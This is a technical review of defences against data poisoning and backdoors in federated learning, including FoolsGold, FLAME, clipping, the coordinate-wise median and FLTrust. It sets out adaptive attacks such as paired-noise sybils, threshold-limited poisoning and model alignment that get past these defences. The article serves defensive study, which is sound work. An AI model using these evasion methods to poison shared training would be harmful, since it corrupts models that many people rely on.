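Fung and colleagues compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum on MNIST, using ten honest clients and increasing the number of sybils from 0 to 9. They gave Multi-Krum the true number of sybils, but it still did badly. The honest clients held different digits, so their updates varied more than the sybils' did, and Multi-Krum discarded honest updates. Fung and colleagues report that Multi-Krum works with up to 33% sybils and fails above that. The 2020 version of the paper added the median and the trimmed mean, which also failed as the number of sybils grew. FoolsGold still worked against nine sybils. The results were similar for a backdoor in which a white pixel in the corner of an image made the model classify it as a 7.

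Fung and colleagues then varied how much the clients' data overlapped. Five sybils relabelled 0s as 1s, and the share of each client's data drawn evenly from all classes was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, set separately for sybils and honest clients. Across the 25 combinations, the highest attack success rate was 0.3% on MNIST and 1.2% on VGGFace2. Even when the honest clients' data were IID, the random choice of training examples kept their updates distinct, while the sybils' relabelled images made their updates similar to one another. The published grid contains only attack success rates, so it doesn't show whether FoolsGold also reduced honest clients' weights.

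An independent test on medical data supports the main claim. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) split records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths. Sybils joined in round 10. The measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. When all the sybils sent the same random vector, FoolsGold gave them a weight of 0 from the first attacked round, and AUC was 0.888 even when they made up 60% of participants, compared with 0.889 without an attack. When sybils trained on real records with inverted labels and made up half of the participants, AUC was 0.892 with FoolsGold and 0.113 with Krum.

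### Sybils that know the rule

Fung and colleagues tried several ways of getting past their defence. When they mixed honest examples into the sybils' data, leaving between 20% and 80% of it poisoned, the attack success rate on MNIST never exceeded 0.3%. Training on smaller batches, which makes updates noisier, succeeded only on the Amazon reviews, where a batch size of one gave a success rate of 4.76%.

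Paired noise is a more serious threat. Two sybils with the same poisoned update a pick a random vector ζ, and one sends a + ζ while the other sends a − ζ. The noise cancels when the server adds the two updates, so the effect on the model is the same as before. If ζ is perpendicular to a, the cosine similarity between the two sybils is

(‖a‖² − ‖ζ‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖ζ‖²)

which is 0 when the noise is as long as the update. The two sybils then look unrelated, and more pairs can join by choosing noise vectors perpendicular to those already in use.

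On MNIST this attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters. When the server compared less than the top 10% of parameters by importance, the comparison no longer included the noise and the attack's success rate fell to nearly 0. When it compared only the top 1%, honest clients also began to look alike and accuracy fell. Weighting each parameter by its size worked about as well as the best cut-off.

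This defence works if the sybils put their noise in unimportant parameters, as Fung and colleagues expect. But paired noise cancels in any parameter, as long as the server gives both sybils the same weight. Every client receives the global model, so an attacker can work out which parameters count as important and put the noise there.

In the second adaptive attack, the sybils calculate their similarity to one another and send poisoned updates only while it is below a threshold M. Otherwise they send noise, which makes their histories less similar again. Fung and colleagues tested this with two sybils on MNIST, with the server weighting parameters by size. FoolsGold detected the attack when M was above 0.27. A lower threshold avoids detection, but each sybil then poisons less often, so the attacker needs more of them. If sybils send poison a quarter of the time, the attacker needs four to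 match one that always sends it.

At M = 0.01, the attacker needs at least 10 sybils for each honest client whose data oppose the attack, whereas under plain averaging it only has to outnumber those clients. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that enough sybils with a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold. They point out that the attacker can't calculate how many it needs, because it doesn't know how many honest clients oppose it, but an attacker that can create accounts freely doesn't need the exact number, since extra sybils only waste effort. Fung and colleagues suggest comparing random subsets of the parameters or of past updates to make the server's measurements harder to predict.

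Tertulino and colleagues evaded FoolsGold with an even simpler method. Each of their sybils added its own noise to a shared random vector, which lowered the expected similarity between sybils from 1 to 0.5. The honest hospitals were then more alike than the sybils, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight. Five sybils among 15 participants had about a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26, and AUC fell to 0.464. With less noise, which kept their similarity above 0.9, even ten sybils failed. Ten identical sybils defeated Krum, but ten very noisy ones didn't.

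The attack was easier in this test because the server didn't weight parameters by importance and because the attacker only wanted to ruin the model, which noise doesn't hinder. An attacker trying to plant a particular wrong answer would lose some of the effect unless the noise cancelled out. The test still shows that FoolsGold depends on sybils being more alike than honest clients. An attacker can freely choose how alike its sybils are, though not how alike the honest clients are.

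### Honest clients that look alike

FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients, because rescaling makes the weights depend on small differences in similarity. For example, three honest clients with nearly the same data might have a similarity of 0.95 between A and B, and 0.90 between each of them and C. The provisional weights are 0.05 for A and B and about 0.15 for C. Rescaling raises C's weight to 1 and the other two to 0.34, and the logit step then reduces A's and B's weights to 0. A and B lose all their influence because they are slightly more similar to each other than to C. If all three similarities were 0.95, every client would have a final weight of 1.

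The history can make this worse, because honest clients with the same kind of data also share a direction that builds up over the rounds. The clearest case in Fung and colleagues' experiments was on KDDCup with a single attacker, where FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker, and the model then did worse on that client's class. Similarly, when a single client tried to plant the white-pixel backdoor on MNIST, the backdoor failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely recognised 7s.

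The loss of accuracy was much greater in a later comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, with IID and non-IID data and two ways of training. These are their MNIST averages for FoolsGold and plain averaging:

| | Plain averaging | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under data poisoning | 89.6% | 49.9% |
| Attack success rate under data poisoning | 76.7% | 47.9% |
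| Accuracy under attacks on the updates themselves | 62.4% | 70.3% |

FoolsGold made data poisoning less successful but lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. It did best when clients sent an update after every training step. In that setting, with non-IID data and attacks on the updates, it reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for averaging. On CIFAR-10, it produced no result under such attacks because of running errors. Zhang and colleagues blame settings that depend on the data and don't adapt to it. The large accuracy loss is also consistent with the server discarding honest clients, though the averages alone can't confirm that.

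### Keeping a record of every client

To keep this history, the server must recognise each client from one round to the next and store a running total of its updates. In the 2020 version, Fung and colleagues describe sybils that leave and rejoin under new names, which could prevent the server from linking their activity. They present FoolsGold as a defence only against sybils that train on the same data and stay in the system. Without the history, the server wouldn't need stable identities, but it would no longer stop the noisy attack.

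Comparing every pair of clients takes little time when there are few of them. In Fung and colleagues' tests, the comparison took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 clients and hardly slowed the training of a deep network. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to almost half a million for 1,000. Werthenbach and Pouwelse reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over plain averaging on CIFAR-10, but they also measured this quadratic growth, and their timing runs used all the memory allocated to them.

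### A lone attacker, and the pairing with Multi-Krum

A single malicious client has no accomplice to resemble, so if its update also differs from the honest ones, FoolsGold gives it full weight and may give the honest clients less. *More is Better (Mostly)*, a 2022 study of backdoors in federated learning on graph data, found that a lone backdoor client received a higher weight than the honest clients. FoolsGold also failed against several clients that each planted a different part of the backdoor's trigger, probably because their updates were dissimilar.

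Because cosine similarity ignores length, a lone client can also scale up its update and keep a weight of 1. Fung and colleagues left such attacks to defences that check magnitude, and proposed combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, setting f to 1.

An experiment on MNIST combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum against two simultaneous attacks. Five sybils relabelled one digit as another, while a separate client sent an update meant to move the global model directly to its own poisoned model. FoolsGold alone did not stop the separate client, and Multi-Krum alone did not stop the sybils. Together, the defences stopped both attacks without interfering with each other.

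However, combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum means the server again has to guess f, the number of attackers. Multi-Krum with f = 1 discards one update per round, which is enough for one attacker whose update stands out. Sybils that disguise their updates with paired noise look like several unrelated clients, so the server would have to raise f to match their number and discard more honest updates in rounds without an attack.

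## How does FLAME combine clustering, clipping and noise?

FLAME (Nguyen et al., USENIX Security 2022) also combines several methods, but the server doesn't have to guess how many attackers there are, as long as they are a minority. It targets backdoors, and each of its three steps deals with a different kind of poisoned update. Clustering removes updates that point in the wrong direction, clipping shrinks those that are too long, and random noise has to destroy any backdoors that get through because their updates are close to the honest ones.

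Nguyen and colleagues want the clustering to remove updates with a large angular deviation, which have the most effect on the model, and to keep most updates from honest clients. They don't expect it to catch every malicious client.

### One round of FLAME

1. Each client sends its locally trained model, Wᵢ.
2. The server computes the cosine distance between every two clients' models.
3. It runs a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1, and drops every model outside the resulting cluster.
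4. It measures how far each model lies from the previous global model G, eᵢ = ‖Wᵢ − G‖, and takes the median of these distances, S. The median covers all n clients, including those it has just dropped.
5. It multiplies each remaining update, Wᵢ − G, by min(1, S/eᵢ).
6. It averages the remaining models with equal weights.
7. It adds a separate random number to every parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = λS. The noise factor λ is a setting.

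The result is the next global model. FLAME uses nothing from earlier rounds, so the server doesn't have to recognise clients from one round to the next, as it does under FoolsGold. (Nguyen and colleagues also built a much slower version in which two servers share the work and neither sees a client's model.)

### Clustering by direction

HDBSCAN groups points that lie close together and labels the rest as outliers. It first stretches distances in sparse regions by replacing the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: that distance, and the distance from each of the two points to its k-th nearest neighbour (McInnes and Healy, 2017, *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*). FLAME sets k to 1, and this leaves every distance unchanged because a point's nearest neighbour is never farther away than any other point.

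HDBSCAN here reduces to single-linkage clustering, which links the two closest models, then the next closest pair, and so on. A model joins a group as soon as it is close to any one member. Every group that reaches n/2 + 1 members becomes a candidate. HDBSCAN chooses among candidates by scoring how long each one persists, measured in 1/distance and multiplied by the number of members.

For example, take ten clients, so that a cluster needs six. Six honest models are all linked at a distance of 0.15, a seventh honest model joins at 0.2, and three malicious models, nearly identical to one another, join at 0.8. The malicious trio forms a tight group early but never reaches six by itself. The candidates then score as follows:

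| Candidate | Exists between distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six honest models | 0.15 and 0.2 | 6 × (6.67 − 5) = 10 |
| Seven honest models | 0.2 and 0.8 | 7 × (5 − 1.25) ≈ 26 |
| All ten models | 0.8 and above | 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 |

The server keeps the seven honest models.

Earlier defences such as Auror used K-means to split the models into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. This removes honest models even when nobody is attacking. It also fails when an attacker plants several backdoors at once, because if there are at least as many backdoors as clusters, some poisoned models are likely to share a cluster with honest ones. FLAME treats every model outside the majority cluster as an outlier, so its clustering doesn't depend on the number of backdoors.

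The paper is unclear about what the server compares. The text refers to the angles between updates and argues that scaling up an update can't affect them. The printed algorithm takes cosine distances between whole local models, for which this isn't true. Suppose the global model is (100, 0) and the clients send the updates from the earlier table. This is how far each one is from the honest update (3, 4):

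| Update | Cosine distance between updates | Cosine distance between whole models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, (4, 3) | 0.04 | 0.00005 |
| Wrong angle, (4, −3) | 1 | 0.0023 |
| Excessive length, (50, 30) | 0.07 | 0.0125 |

A scaled-up update looks almost the same as an honest client's when FLAME's clustering compares updates, so clipping has to deal with it, but it is the most obvious outlier when the clustering compares whole models. Anyone who reimplements FLAME has to choose which to compare, and the choice changes which attacks the clustering stops.

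Single linkage is prone to what McInnes and Healy call chaining, where a few stray points between two groups can join them into one, and an attacker can supply those points.

### Clipping to the median

Suppose five clients send updates of length 2, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 9. The median is 2.4, so S = 2.4.

| Length | Multiplied by | Length after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
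| 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2.6 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 2.4 |

If all five updates pass the clustering, the longest can now move the average by 2.4/5 = 0.48 instead of 1.8. Sending an update of length 9,000 would not help the attacker, because the median stays within the range of honest lengths as long as honest clients are the majority.

The server includes the dropped models when it computes S because the clustering may wrongly remove many honest clients. The attacker may then hold a majority of those that remain and could set a median taken over them alone.

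Clipping also slightly shortens the honest client's update of length 2.6. Median clipping shortens almost half of the updates in every round, even without an attack. The effect on training was small in a test without attackers on six types of household device, where FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of the accuracy of undefended training.

A fixed clipping bound works badly because honest updates get shorter as training goes on. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on network traffic, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. A bound of 10 let the backdoor succeed completely once at least 35% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned. Using the median update length as the bound kept the attack success rate at 0% and accuracy high.

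### How much noise there is

Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for image classification and word prediction, and 0.01 for network traffic. In the five-client example, λ = 0.001 gives σ = 0.0024 for each parameter.

The noise on each parameter is small, but FLAME adds it to every parameter, so over d parameters its total length is about √d × σ. The image model has about 2.7 million parameters, so the noise vector is about 1.6 times as long as S, the longest update that clipping allows. The ratio is 4.5 for the word predictor, which has about 20 million parameters, and about 7 for the traffic model, which has 507,000.

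But the noise points in a random direction. Along any one direction, including the attacker's, it typically moves the image model by only 0.001 × S. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all pass the clustering, they can push the model by 0.2 × S, 200 times as far. So the noise can't hide a coordinated push. It might still break a backdoor by disturbing the many parameters the backdoor depends on, but only experiments can show whether it does.

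### What the noise theorem proves

Nguyen and colleagues support the choice of σ with a theorem based on differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without revealing any one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of outputs E,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ E] + δ

With small ε and δ, the output hardly depends on any single record. The usual way to achieve this is to add normal noise in proportion to the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the result. The classical formula for the noise's standard deviation is σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

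Under FLAME's theorem, a differentially private model with clipping bound S is "backdoor-free" if the server adds noise with σ = λS, where λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. Reading this as a guarantee has three problems.

The first is the meaning of "backdoor-free". Nguyen and colleagues let D₁ be the clean data and D₂ the poisoned data, and reason that training would probably produce the same model from either, so the backdoor is gone. This reasoning is sound when ε is close to zero and the datasets differ in one record. But an attacker poisons many records, usually on many clients, and the theorem sets no upper limit on ε. The theorem also doesn't include the attack success rate. It defines a model as backdoor-free if it is differentially private, so the protection it guarantees depends on how private the model is.

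The proof then substitutes S for the sensitivity. It starts with noise added to each local model, scaled to that model's own sensitivity Δᵢ, and correctly shows that averaging the noisy models is equivalent to adding noise once to the average, with a size that depends on (1/n²) × ΣΔᵢ². The server can't calculate this quantity without seeing the clients' data, so the proof replaces it with S². If every Δᵢ equalled S, the exact value would be S²/n, and with 100 clients the replacement would give ten times the necessary noise. With that many clients, the replacement therefore gives enough noise unless sensitivities are typically more than ten times S, which the proof doesn't rule out. Nguyen and colleagues only hypothesise that a model's sensitivity grows with the size of its weights, and an attacker controls how its own model depends on its data.

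The formal argument covers only linear models. According to a second theorem, which explains why clustering and clipping reduce the noise needed, backdoored models with a large angle or length have high sensitivity. The proof takes the model's output to be |w| × |x| × cos θ, which holds for a linear model but not for a neural network. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for neural networks, noting that the problem is open for deep networks even when one party holds all the data.

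### The privacy budget that λ implies

The appendix gives the ε behind each λ as 3,705 for images, 4,191 for words and 395 for network traffic, and calls these values "standard DP parameters". Privacy guarantees become meaningful when ε is around 1, where one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 395, the limit is a factor of about 10¹⁷¹, so an outcome that would practically never happen with clean data could be certain with poisoned data without violating the guarantee.

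The true budgets are larger still, because the classical formula doesn't apply to such values. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state it only for ε below 1 and prove that for any ε, with δ of practical size, the noise must be at least Δ/√(2ε). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, prove that the classical formula fails for large ε and list many other papers that made the same mistake. With σ = λΔ, Balle and Wang's bound means that ε is at least 1/(2λ²):

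| Experiment | λ | ε according to Nguyen and colleagues | Smallest ε the noise can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.001 | 3,705 | 500,000 |
| Words | 0.001 | 4,191 | 500,000 |
| Network traffic | 0.01 | 395 | 5,000 |

For an ε just under 1 with δ = 0.001, λ would have to be about 3.8, thousands of times the noise added to the image model.

This calculation takes S as the sensitivity, as the theorem does, which is unfavourable to FLAME because one client among 100 can move the average by only about S/100. With that smaller sensitivity, λ = 0.001 gives an ε of at least 50 for one client in one round. But 20 malicious clients acting together can move the average by S/5, which raises the minimum ε to 20,000. Every further round adds to the total ε, and the attacker can also influence which models pass the clustering.

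The result that FLAME builds on needs a far smaller privacy budget ε. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, prove that a model trained with differential privacy makes larger errors on outliers, such as poisoned examples, than on normal data, which means it hasn't learned the outliers. But their lower bound on the difference subtracts 2 × (e^(cε) − 1), where c is the number of outliers, along with other terms. Since they measure errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound falls below zero and guarantees no difference once c × ε exceeds about 0.4.

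Differential privacy can certify that a federated model withstands any attack by a limited number of malicious clients, if the privacy budget is small. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a server that clips every update, adds noise to the sum and tracks the privacy loss over all rounds. The number of clients is limited because the budget for a group of k clients is k times that for one. In the paper's experiments, more noise didn't always raise the number of malicious clients that a prediction could withstand, because too much noise made the model inaccurate. The number also fell when clients' data differed more. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends such certificates to attackers who alter both the training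 data and the input at prediction time, with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It doesn't cover federated training, and both papers certify robustness only to limited changes.

FLAME's noise is far below what these proofs require, so the case for FLAME is empirical.

### Attacks and rival defences

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on three main tasks: predicting the next word in Reddit posts, classifying CIFAR-10 images, and detecting malicious traffic from household devices (the "IoT traffic" data). Their main attack was Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker trains its model to stay close to honest ones and then scales up the update. They also tested a distributed backdoor (DBA), which splits the trigger among several clients; an edge-case backdoor, which uses rare inputs; a PGD attack, which keeps the model within a set distance of the global one during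 training; and an untargeted attack.

| Attack | Data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | IoT traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| DBA | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
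| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Untargeted | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 46.7% | 91.3% |

Accuracy on Reddit is low because predicting the next word is hard. Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME lowers main-task accuracy by less than 0.4% in all experiments. The constrain-and-scale rows are consistent with this, but accuracy fell by 5 percentage points in the edge-case test and by 3.7 in the PGD test.

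They also compared FLAME with six other defences under constrain-and-scale. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then main-task accuracy, in percent.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | IoT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7 | – / 92.2 | – / 100 |
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
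| Auror | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
| AFA, another filter | 100 / 22.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 87.4 |
| Clipping and noise only | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| Median of each parameter | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

FLAME was the only defence that stopped the attack on all three datasets and kept accuracy close to normal. The median also stopped every attack, but it lost 42 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. FoolsGold worked only on Reddit, where users' data differ most, and AFA worked only on CIFAR-10, where each client held a random set of images. Krum failed on all three datasets. Some defences helped the attacker by removing honest models and keeping poisoned ones, which raised the malicious share of the average.

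Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the rival defences, and this table covers one attack. FoolsGold failed on CIFAR-10 here, but in Fung and colleagues' own runs on IID data it kept the attack success rate below 2%. The attackers in those runs only relabelled images and did not try to resemble honest clients.

### What each step contributes

Nguyen and colleagues tested how clustering and clipping reduce the noise needed by training on IoT traffic at three noise levels, with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then main-task accuracy, in percent.

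| σ | Noise only | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

With clustering, the backdoor was gone at the lowest noise level tested. Noise alone had to be ten times stronger to remove it, and at that strength it ruined the model. The test had no run without noise, so it can't show whether noise still had any effect once clustering had removed the attackers.

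How the server combines the steps also matters. On CIFAR-10, K-means clustering followed by a fixed clipping bound and fixed noise left the attack success rate at 51.9% and accuracy at 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME.

### What "TPR" and "TNR" mean in the paper

Nguyen and colleagues report how well the clustering works as a "true positive rate" (TPR) and a "true negative rate" (TNR), but their formulas define something else. Normally, the true positive rate is the share of malicious models that the server catches, and the true negative rate is the share of honest models that it keeps. The paper's formulas are:

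- TPR = malicious models rejected / all models rejected
- TNR = honest models kept / all models kept

Their TPR is what statisticians call precision, and it falls when the server rejects honest clients. Their TNR shows how clean the average is.

Krum's results suggest that the tables do use these formulas. On IoT traffic, Krum's TPR is 24.2% and its TNR is 0%. The formulas give these values if 25 of 100 clients are malicious and Krum keeps one malicious model, since 24 of the 99 rejected models are then malicious. The usual true positive rate would be 96%.

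The same reading of TPR and TNR shows how many honest clients FLAME drops. On IoT traffic, its TPR of 59.5% and TNR of 100% fit 42 rejections, 25 malicious and 17 honest. On Reddit, where Krum's figures imply 10 malicious clients among 100, FLAME's TPR of 22.2% and TNR of 100% fit 45 rejections, 35 of them honest. The Reddit average therefore included no malicious models but left out more than a third of the honest clients. On CIFAR-10 the TNR was 86.2%, so about one in seven of the models kept was malicious, but the backdoor still failed.

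The paper doesn't use its printed formula consistently, though. In one case, half the clients were malicious and FLAME accepted every model. The paper reports a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%, which match the usual definitions, but the printed formula would give a TNR of 50%.

### When half the clients are malicious, and when data differ

Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60%, and FLAME worked only below 50%. At exactly 50%, it filtered out nothing. Above that, the majority cluster consisted mostly of poisoned models, and the server dropped the honest models.

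The number of clients can vary between rounds as long as most of them are honest. In one test, the server drew between 60 and 90 clients per round from a population of 100 that included 25 malicious ones, and the attack success rate was 0% in every round. At most 25 of 60 clients (42%) could be malicious in any round, so honest clients were always the majority.

To test FLAME on non-IID data, Nguyen and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups, one per class, and varied the share of each client's images that came from its group's class. The attack success rate under constrain-and-scale was 0% at every share. When the data were very non-IID, the clustering no longer detected the poisoned models, and FLAME relied on clipping and noise to stop the attack. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.9% when 60% of each client's images came from one class to 91.0% when all of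 them did. But these figures come from a round in which the global model was already close to convergence, so they don't measure how well a model would learn from the beginning if the server kept dropping clients with unusual data.

### The authors' own adaptive attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tested three attacks that exploit knowledge of how FLAME works, all on IoT traffic.

In one test of FLAME, 40 malicious clients out of 100 planted up to eight different backdoors to confuse the clustering. The attack success rate was 0%. The reported TPR of 95.2% and TNR of 100% are consistent with the server rejecting all 40 malicious models and two honest ones. FLAME also stopped an attack in which each malicious client planted four backdoors at once.

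In the second attack, called model obfuscation, malicious clients added noise to their models to change the cosine distances. A noise level of 0.034 did this without weakening the backdoor, but the attack success rate under FLAME was still 0%.

In the third attack, model alignment, the attacker has each malicious client poison a different share of its data. If they all poisoned the same share, the poisoned models would form a separate group, with a gap between them and the honest ones. Varying the share can fill that gap. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, 80 of the 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random share of its data between 5% and 20%.

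| | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | Paper's TPR | Paper's TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | 100% | 92.0% | 0% | 33.0% |
| All of FLAME | 0% | 100% | 5.7% | 33.3% |

With clustering only, every model the server rejected was honest, and two thirds of those it kept were malicious. This works out to keeping all 80 malicious models and about 40 of the 120 honest ones. Clustering alone was therefore worse than no filtering, which would have left the malicious share of the average at 40%. A likely cause is chaining, in which the lightly poisoned models link the heavily poisoned ones to the nearest honest models, and together they form the majority cluster.

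Clipping and noise then removed the backdoor on their own. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an attacker weakens its updates by moving them closer to the honest ones, and that the noise removes the remaining effect. But the updates were still strong enough to plant the backdoor completely when the server only clustered. Clipping to the median length over all 200 clients probably mattered a lot, because that median stayed at the length of an honest update even though most of the models left after clustering were malicious.

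The same may not hold on other tasks. This model kept 100% accuracy under eight times the noise that FLAME needed, and its λ was ten times higher than that of the image and word models. Nguyen and colleagues tested the alignment attack only on this dataset. Other researchers have since reported attacks that get past FLAME, though Nguyen and colleagues dispute two of these reports in an extended version of their paper.

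## What do the related tests measure, and what does each assume?

Clipping, which probably protected FLAME against the alignment attack, can also work as a defence by itself. In the simplest version, the server chooses one bound S in advance and applies it in every round.

### A fixed bound on length

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, first considered a server that ignores every update whose norm exceeds a threshold S. In their experiments the server clips long updates instead, because they assumed that the attacker knows S and never exceeds it, which makes ignoring long updates no better than clipping them.

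"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" tested a bound S on the length of each client's update, using EMNIST digits handwritten by 3,383 people and 30 clients per round. One attacker, present in every round, tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. It trained a backdoored model within a distance of S/30 from the global one, then multiplied the update by 30 to cancel the averaging. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it unless the server also added a little random noise. The attacker could move the model by 0.1 per round under the first bound and 0.17 under the second, so the margin between success and failure was small.

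Norm bounding assumes that the server knows how long honest updates are and that a backdoored update must be longer. Neither assumption always holds. Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the bound, S, and note that an attacker might do better by searching directly for the worst update within it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) later reported that three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still had success rates of 60% to 70% with a bound of 10, and that one on a dataset of tweets still had a rate of about 43% with a bound of 15. Lengths aren't comparable between models, so a tighter bound might have worked there, with some loss of accuracy.

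The test has an advantage over all the others in this section because it can be applied to each update separately. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could therefore prove cryptographically that their updates are within the bound, without showing them to the server.

### One parameter at a time

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that ignore both length and direction and treat every parameter separately. Under the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the n values it received for each parameter. The trimmed mean is the rule from Chen and colleagues' experiments, and here β is the share of values that the server drops at each end before averaging. If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for some parameter, the plain average is 10.84. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean with β = 20%. (Bulyan's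 second step is a rule of this kind.)

Suppose that each of n clients holds b examples and that a share a of the clients is malicious. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, Yin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is roughly

- trimmed mean: a/√b + 1/√(nb)
- median: a/√b + 1/√(nb) + 1/b

leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the model. They also show that no algorithm can improve on the rate for the trimmed mean. A client that learned only from its own data would have an error of about 1/√b. The attackers add a share a of that, and 1/√(nb) is the error that would remain if nobody attacked. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 10 attackers, every term is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a client working alone. With 10,000 clients the averaging term falls to 0.001, but the median's extra term stays at 0.01.

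The trimmed mean needs β to be at least the malicious share, so the server has to guess f again. The median has no such setting. Both proofs assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. The median's proof also assumes that the values for each parameter are not too skewed, and the trimmed mean's proof assumes that they don't have heavy tails. Skew matters because the median discards values that only a minority of clients send. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) but their median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change.

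Model size also affects the error of the median and trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares them with the best possible rules, assuming only a limit σ on how much honest gradients vary in any one direction. When the malicious share is a, the best rules have an error of about σ√a, while the median and trimmed mean have an error of about σ√(a·d), where d is the number of model parameters. With a million parameters, the second error is about 1,000 times larger.

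### A reference that clients can't influence

Comparing clients with one another can't work once most of them are malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, get around this by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own, the root dataset. About 100 examples can be enough, which people could label by hand. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the global model on the root dataset, as a client would, and obtains a reference update u₀.
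2. It gives each client a trust score, tᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of uᵢ and u₀).
3. It rescales every update to the length of u₀, so that ūᵢ = uᵢ × ‖u₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust: (t₁ū₁ + … + tₙūₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ).

If the reference is (3, 4) and three clients send (4, 3), (50, 30) and (4, −3), their trust scores are 0.96, 0.93 and 0. The second update shrinks to (4.3, 2.6), and the trust-weighted average is about (4.1, 2.8). Plain averaging would give (19.3, 10).

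Unlike clipping, the rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues argue that short updates more often come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the influence of the poisoned ones. They leave u₀ out of the average because its trust score would always be 1, and the root dataset is too small to justify that much weight.

The server divides each trust score by the total, so an update's weight depends only on its trust relative to the others. If honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1 to a noisy reference, a poisoned update with a similarity of 0.2 gets twice the weight of an honest one.

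In tests on six datasets with a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples, FLTrust kept accuracy close to that of plain averaging without an attack. A digit classifier trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4% even when 60% of clients were malicious and designed their updates to defeat it. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate on the same data from 10% to 90%.

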